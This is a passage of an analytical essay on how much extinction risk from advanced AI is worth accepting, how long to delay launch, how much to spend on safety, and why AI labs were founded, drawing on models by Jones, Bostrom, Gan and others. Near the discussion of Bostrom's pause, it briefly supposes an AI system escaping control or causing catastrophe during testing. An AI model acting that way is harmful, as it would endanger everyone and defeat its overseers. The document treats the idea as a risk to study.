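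If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already 6, the planner should never run AI. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but a planner with logarithmic utility would have to know which was right before choosing between 40 years of AI and none.

The planner also stops well before 40 years if extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more averse to risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c units of well-being. That is 6 units today and 7 with infinite wealth, so there is little left to gain. The value v is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner runs AI for four and a half years and accepts a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years,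 at a risk of 2%.

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With γ at 2, somebody who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. In slides from November, Jones (2025) also wondered whether entrepreneurs might be less averse to risk than other people. If so, a founder could sincerely think a one-in-three risk is reasonable, even though most of the people exposed to it would refuse any risk above a few per cent.

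### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also considers cases in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, or makes people infinitely rich immediately.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate |
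|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%. Infinite wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7, which alone would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would achieve part of that gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk.

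Longer lives justify much more risk than growth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person who avoids dying of cancer gains the same kind of thing that a person killed by AI loses. So a planner who would accept only a 4.9% risk of extinction for growth alone would accept 29% if AI also halved the death rate. In this model, More's objection to Joy that delay kills people is therefore a much stronger argument for taking the risk than any promise of wealth.

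Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. For someone who considers only their own survival, the two are the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two outcomes should not count equally, and that their view might justify more caution.

When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, as Bostrom would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result appears to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the planner in Jones's model must adopt AI now or never. A planner who could wait a century for a safer version should wait, since the delay would lose only one century of longer lives out of a practically endless series. Jones mentions the possibility of delaying until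 the risk is lower but leaves it out of the model.

### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, provided the spending eliminated the risk.

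Spending to reduce AI risk would probably have limited effect, so Jones limits how much it can achieve. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, that is nearly $5 trillion a year.

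Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would make it best to spend nothing.

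For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. The comparison shows how much people will pay to avoid dying, but not how much a dollar of AI safety research reduces the risk. That effect is the weakest part of his model, and nobody has measured it. The field also could not usefully absorb trillions of dollars any time soon. Jones's more modest conclusion, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Gilson, 2026), is easier to accept.

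The main case gives no weight to future generations. Counting them as equal in number to the people now alive raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. The person-affecting and impersonal views therefore both support heavy spending on safety, and they differ far more about whether to wait than about this spending.

### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues from a person-affecting perspective that launching a superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day without it.

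The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would cure ageing and hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

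(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

This high break-even risk comes almost entirely from the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it added none and did not make life better, no risk would be worth taking. Discounting matters almost as much. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to 44%.

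Critics took the 97% as a recommendation. Bostrom replied to one of them online that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. Among other things, the model leaves out how the benefits are shared and that people may value the next 40 years more than the last 40 of a 1,400-year life. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with Bostrom's advice against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

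The same critic proposed a bargain in which 97% of people die for certain and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, yet the simple model treats it as equal to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the bargain to the gamble, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people differs morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Those distinctions are fair, but they don't support his calculation, because they are reasons to think that life expectancy is a poor guide to whether such a gamble is right.

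### How long to wait

The choice between now and never is artificial, because researchers can use a delay to make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year until launch, while people keep dying at the old rate. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch, n the rate afterwards and r the rate at which the risk falls. The planner should wait until the risk has fallen to

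(m − n) / (m + r).

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting the first year makes the launch about 2.5 percentage points safer. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but that death is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first, but the safety gain shrinks as the risk falls. After 8.8 years the gain from waiting longer only equals the loss, and the planner launches with a 32% risk of killing everyone.

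The table gives the best waiting time for other starting points, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Risk today | 1% safer each year | 5% safer | 20% safer | 50% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |
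| Risk at launch after a wait | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% |

When safety research is very productive, the planner needs to wait only a short time. When it is nearly useless, waiting achieves little while people die, so the planner goes ahead despite a high level of risk. The planner waits longest when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible.

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch, and risk aversion. The rows below show how these change the case that starts at 50% extinction risk and becomes 5% safer each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

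| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Moderate risk aversion | About 9 years | About 31% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because much of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. If life is also better after launch, the wait shortens again. Risk aversion lengthens it, but not by much, partly because Bostrom assumes a mild degree of it, based on studies in health economics. Someone that risk-averse would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in exchange for doubling their remaining life if they survived. Many people would surely refuse that bet, and for them the waits should be longer.

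The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among some eight billion people is only about 0.75% a year. Deaths over the next few years would therefore be about a third of the number in the model. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so most of them would still die during a 50-year delay. With realistic death rates, the best wait in the example would probably be well over a decade instead of 8.8 years.

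Older and younger people would also want different launch dates, which averages obscure. Under the same formula, an 80-year-old with ten years left would launch immediately at a risk of 50%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would wait about 15 years. Bostrom notes that the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch too, since they have less to lose, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait.

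### The same choice on the impersonal view

Bostrom's paper leaves the impersonal calculation for future work, which he says may never happen, but it cites an existing version, a 2021 model by Damon Binder. The model compares the danger of launching AI with the other threats humanity would face while waiting to launch it. Ordinary deaths don't count toward the risk of waiting, because new people are born and civilization continues. Only the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization counts.

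The formula for how long to wait is nearly the same, with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes in place of the death rate. Suppose again that the risk from AI is 50% and falls by 5% each year, and that all other causes together carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which a successful launch would remove. The impersonal planner should wait about 64 years, until the risk from AI is about 2%, compared with 8.8 years and a remaining risk of 32% on the person-affecting view. If the other dangers are ten times worse, at 1% a year, the impersonal planner should wait only about 22 years.

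The impersonal view does not always favour a very long delay. In another model that Bostrom cites, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances, because people would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on safety. But for any plausible level of other dangers, a planner who counts future generations waits much longer than one who doesn't.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

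Researchers can learn only a limited amount about the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can build a superintelligence, and safety research makes moderate progress on weaker systems. In the second, developers have a system capable of superintelligence but don't yet use it widely. They can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, remains fast for about a year, then slows as the easier problems run out.

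A hypothetical example shows why a short pause at that point is attractive. Suppose the completed system carries a 20% risk, and three months of testing cut it by five percentage points, to 15%. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, deaths during those months would offset only about half a point of that gain. If another full year of testing cut the risk by only three quarters of a point, it wouldn't be worth the wait, because deaths during that year would be equivalent to about two points. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until the system exists, then pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. In some versions of the model, it is better to speed up development so that the productive part of the pause starts sooner.

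He adds that the planner should choose a policy instead of a launch date, launching early if safety tests go well and waiting if they go badly. This works only if whoever is in charge is willing to act on a bad result. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers or by becoming permanent.

Bostrom's advice to hurry to the stage where AI can be built and tested, then pause before launch, depends on his model's assumption that AI can kill everyone only at the moment of launch. If a system could escape or cause a catastrophe while people were still building and testing it, hurrying to that stage would bring the danger forward along with the research. Bostrom considers the possibility that partly finished AI might make the world more dangerous by spreading new weapons, but he concludes that this is a reason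 to keep the pause short.

A recent model puts the danger earlier. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who uses pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. In Gan's scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with most of the danger in the last three months.

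Without any safety research, the final system would be 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all of the developer's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17 months in total. Including the permitted delay, they have 30 months. But if safety research turned out to be only half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy. The regulator has to make these promises before anyone knows how productive the research will be.

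Gan also describes a plan that would work if safety research were at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The developer devotes all its computing power to safety for the first year. By the end of that year, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can carry out the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and continue safety research with the rest. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had.

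In this model it is usually best to pause at the beginning. A year's pause at the start, with the research computing power moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because what people learn protects every later system. A later pause is clearly better only if research on stronger systems is three times as productive and half of what people learned on the early systems no longer applies to the final one. Even then, waiting until the ninth month lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom may be right that the last stage is the best time to learn, but in Gan's model this justifies hurrying through the earlier stages only under demanding conditions.

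### Children, consent and the rest of the world

Most people want their children to live and humanity to continue after them, and neither wish depends on a theory about future generations. Bostrom replies that concern for family probably cancels out, because a grandmother may want to delay development for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to speed it up for hers. That is a reasonable reply about family, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

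The simple model can include that wish. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without AI. The break-even risk becomes

1,360 / (1,400 + W).

If W is 40, meaning that people care about humanity's survival as much as about the rest of their own lives, the maximum acceptable extinction risk falls only from 97% to 94%. If W is 1,400, it falls to 49%. With 3% discounting, valuing humanity's survival as much as one's remaining life lowers it from 44% to 28%. So critics who want to reject the gamble on these grounds alone need to show either that people care a great deal about humanity's future or that they place little value on living for centuries.

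People disagree about the evidence on how much societies care about future generations. A critic pointed out in the online discussion that countries plan for nuclear waste to stay sealed for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on future ones, and often leave debts for later generations to pay. Both points are true, but neither shows what people would choose if extinction were at stake. People can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

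The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in Bostrom's model. He expects that most people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. They might just be reacting to a strange question, but the model depends on people wanting very long lives, and many say they don't. Bostrom argues that they are thinking of the frailty and loneliness of old age as it is now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that people are reluctant to trade the life they have for a better one, as the gamble would require.

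Other critics objected that the calculations consider too few alternatives, since medicine might make progress against ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a much longer wait. In one of his examples, a 90% fall in the rate of ageing within five years might make it sensible to launch AI in 50 years. But he thinks such progress has been slow so far. Another critic pointed out that AI could lead to something worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used it to rule everyone else for ever. Every calculation in this section treats death as the worst outcome, so including worse ones would lower the acceptable risk.

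Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The comparison with surgery makes the omission especially noticeable, because surgeons ask their patients first. Häggström concedes that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Bostrom could reply that people who die during a delay didn't consent to that either, but failing to rescue people is different from exposing them to a new danger. Even a majority vote would expose billions of people to a risk they had refused.

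Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself a way to disown the argument, since the paper repeatedly favours early launch dates and then says that it "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying that he does not fully endorse the person-affecting view and finds it useful to study a complicated ethical question one part at a time. Philosophers normally work this way, and Bostrom's earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. The danger is that readers may remember the surgery comparison and the 97% figure but forget the conditions attached to them. Häggström worries most that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, might read the paper and find another reason to press ahead.

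## Why people who feared AI founded AI companies

Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with bridge engineers' target of less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. Founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had also named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Such founders most often give the reason Drexler gave for nanotechnology in 1986, that somebody will build it, so it should be somebody careful.

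### DeepMind and a minute with Peter Thiel

Shane Legg had ties to Yudkowsky's circle before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. Shortly before starting the company, he described in an online comment a possible AI organization that would back several teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on safety once a team made serious progress.

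Legg told TIME that he often raised the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any mental task a human can, to see how people would react. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

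Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were founding one of the first companies that set out to build AGI, and they needed an investor who didn't think the idea was crazy. The Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start, was a good place to look. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 summit, mainly to get one minute with the investor Peter Thiel. According to *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky, despite his fears about AI, introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

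DeepMind ran short of money within a few years. *Book review*, another post about the same biography, says that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 and that DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked fundraising even more.

### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

Early in 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book on it. Like Bostrom, he expected the danger to come from indifference, which he compared to people washing bacteria off their hands without malice. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology and thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

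By May, Altman was thinking about building AI himself. In an email to Elon Musk quoted by Tom's Hardware, he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." In June he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports that, as president, Altman would have committed perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

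Musk distrusted Google partly because he had fallen out with its co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk also feared Hassabis. In a 2016 email he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news.

OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015. In an email from that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders also intended to share the benefits of AI, and perhaps the technology itself, as widely as possible. Within days, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable in which well-meaning people, worried that one country might monopolize atomic weapons, send every household instructions for building one, and both hemispheres blow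 up within a week. Openness would protect people against a single powerful owner, but not against an AI that is dangerous no matter who runs it.

OpenAI's founders soon distrusted each other too. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and so opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left, and in 2023 he started a rival company, xAI. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity while they raced each other to build a superintelligence.

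### What Amodei told Yudkowsky in 2013

Amodei's views before he worked in AI are unusually well documented. On October 27, 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he met Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of the meeting.

Yudkowsky argued that builders had to design an AI for safety from the start, because he had little hope of making a careless project safe at the end. Amodei doubted that a system would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its parts, such as a learned vision system. According to a summary by MIRI, he also found it implausible that an AI built to maximize smiles would fill the universe with smiling faces, as in one of Yudkowsky's standard examples. He thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner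 workings of an AI that only answers questions.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how hard it would be to rally people behind safety. Amodei thought it would be relatively easy, as did Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei pointed out that fears about a particle collider had received some attention even though they were far less plausible than the old fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky expected governments not to understand AI at all. He said that his strategy was heavily influenced by the failure of Drexler's Foresight Institute to win over academics.

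Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, warned that it might be dangerous to do AI safety research in public, because somebody could use the knowledge to build unsafe AI. Anthropic would later face the same problem.

Amodei entered the field in 2014, and by 2017 he was one of two people on OpenAI's safety team. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), quotes a podcast from that year in which Amodei said he hoped AI organizations could learn to cooperate. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert an arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one side's recollection of a bitter dispute, but it fits with Amodei's later decision to leave with several colleagues,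 who founded Anthropic with him in 2021.

Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an institution that seems to be going astray ("exit") and staying to try to change it ("voice"). Amodei tried to change OpenAI from within, then left, but he also started a competitor, a third response that has become common in AI.

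### The argument and its premises

The argument for founding a careful AI company is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that its danger depends on who builds it and how. On this view, only the people with the most advanced systems can do the most important safety research and influence their rivals, so careful people should be among those who build powerful AI.

"Coming anyway" could mean that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, or that somebody will build it just as soon without the new company. Altman's email supports only the weaker claim, which is very plausible because AI is useful at every stage and depends on computers that people want for other reasons. But even if AI is coming eventually, a new company can do harm by making it arrive sooner. The stronger claim was hard to defend in 2010, when few people were trying to build AGI and Legg gave only even odds of human-level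 AI by 2028. It was much easier for Anthropic's founders to defend in 2021, when OpenAI and Google, which owned DeepMind, were already trying. So the first premise had become more accurate partly because earlier founders had acted on it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for the second premise. Amodei holds that developers affect the chance of disaster because they decide how to train a system, how well to test it, what safeguards to add and whether to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. For him, the question was therefore how to build AI as well as whether to build it. The premise is most convincing if alignment is difficult but feasible, so that careful developers succeed where careless ones fail. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can align a superintelligence with current methods, it makes little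 difference who tries.

The third premise combines a claim about research with one about influence. Karnofsky makes the claim about research in the 2013 transcript, where he says that the right laboratory is one in which "you're able to poke your AI", not pure theory. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two arguments for this claim. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the safety research themselves. Both are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best systems, but they don't show that the researchers have to own them, since a company could give outsiders access. In 2021, however, outsiders had no right to such access, and a company could withdraw it at any time.

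Amodei calls the claim about influence the "Race to the Top". He says it means showing that responsible practices work, so that rivals adopt them to compete for staff, customers and reputation. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His best example is recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

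Amodei then concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He calls this a real tension and says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, though he thinks its record supports the strategy. Anthropic's success gives it influence over other companies, but also gives them a reason to hurry. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being in front.

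The conclusion also depends on the founders being more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than DeepMind, Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, and Musk thought he would be safer than all of them. At most one company can be the most careful, so a founder's sincere belief is not enough reason to accept the claim. The unilateralist's curse applies to founders too. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that some people in 2015 already thought aligning a superintelligence might be really difficult, and that "none of them founded OpenAI."

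### Cures, money, status and China

Amodei started out as a biologist and wanted better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He writes that he moved into AI because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. His training and the timing of the move fit this account. He also expects AI to reduce poverty and improve life in general. In 2015 Altman thought AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems but that this was "not the default case", so the promise of abundance seems to have mattered less to him then.

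The evidence that money motivated the founders is mixed. Altman's first proposal to Musk was to give the technology to the world through a non-profit, but it also offered researchers "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman was thinking about money within two years. Money alone doesn't explain why founders who could have become rich in less alarming ways chose to build AI. But developing AI takes enormous sums, so even a founder who doesn't care about wealth soon has to please investors.

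*Making Sense of the Death Race* puts more weight on status, optimism and a failure to imagine the danger vividly. Its best evidence is Musk's statement in June 2025, after years of warnings, that he had realized AI was happening whether he took part or not and would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought the outcome would most likely be good but said that, even if it wasn't, he'd at least like to be alive to see it. Wanting to see the outcome is not a reason to think that his taking part makes anyone safer.

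Amodei now also argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." *Making Sense of the Death Race* objects that AI researchers cite China today but didn't when OpenAI began. The documents from 2015 support this. Altman named Google in his email, and in his second blog post he dismissed the worry that modest regulation would let another country win, saying American companies had a "huge head start". But Chinese companies are far closer to the frontier than they were in 2015, so fear of China may justify some of what American companies do today, even though it can't explain why OpenAI's founders started it.

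Cynics offer a simpler explanation, that talk of extinction is advertising or an attempt to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander rejects this because Amodei discussed the danger before he worked in AI, and because people with nothing to sell are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the same supplement as *Making Sense of the Death Race*, points out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left extinction off his list of concerns. He would probably have mentioned it if he were using it as a sales pitch.

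So the fear was real, at least when they first expressed it, but that doesn't settle whether founding the companies was wise. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* says that MIRI's staff, who shared the fear, told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and advised Amodei against his relentless effort to make AI systems larger.

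### A race in numbers

Whether a new company makes everyone safer depends partly on how the others respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of this. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

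Let μ be 1 and e be 0.5, so that each team thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes one point more likely to win, and winning is worth 0.5 × s more than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds a point of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With two teams, that is half of all cases. At full safety the gain and the cost are both half a point, so neither team cuts its precautions. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the cost falls to a fifth of a point. Each team keeps cutting until

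0.5 × s = 0.2,

which gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. None of the teams has become more reckless by nature. Each has simply noticed that it will probably lose, in which case its own precautions protect nobody.

Now suppose that every team learns the others' capabilities. The strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions enough that the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking it. If it leads by 0.2, its safety level can be at most 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level below 0.2. The runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 20% chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40% chance that the leader succeeds, and it stays behind. A lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety, but the average lead is only a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

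The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is higher with three teams than with two, and higher when teams know each other's progress than when they know nothing. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 4 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

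This partly supports the critics. All the teams in the model have the same values, so it can't represent a founder who cares more about safety than the others do. It does show that good intentions aren't enough, since every team in it would prefer a safe outcome. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. AI founders mostly did the opposite, and those who distrusted an existing company set up another.

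### What newer models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI laboratories. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The scenario, taken from his work on risk ceilings, covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Racing laboratories go at the scenario's full speed, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule bound all three, the pace that was best for the laboratories themselves would take 69 months and carry a 4% chance of catastrophe, even without counting losses to the rest of the world.

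The contest for first place accounts for most of the gap in risk. When Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap disappears, but the share averages 65% when he also removes the causes in the opposite order. These figures can't prove that real companies are racing, because Gan assumes how fast they go and then calculates how strong the competition must be to explain that speed.

Two of Gan's results bear on the Race to the Top. If every laboratory devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times as much as in the baseline, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. That would be a great success for a company trying to spread good practice, but a common limit on speed would reduce the risk much more. And if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also gives some unexpected support to OpenAI's founding idea. If all laboratories published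 their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. But in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches people who want to do harm.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* when two rival firms can both stop racing. A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month would raise profits permanently by 3% and carries a 2% chance of ending everything, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 4%, it would rather stop, provided the rival stops too. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop in time. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, both may race until disaster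 is certain.

This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how close their rivals are, so the leader knows how much it can cut safety and still win. In the newer one, they learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop too. A company that wants to make the race less dangerous should therefore be more open about its restraint than about its progress.

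*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents the most pessimistic of these models. Tan argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race, because each side suffers it whoever causes it. In a simple example, being first is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether or not you hold back. Going first is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, and waiting is worth −100. Going first is better by 9, and the difference would still be 9 if the catastrophe were worth −1,000,000.

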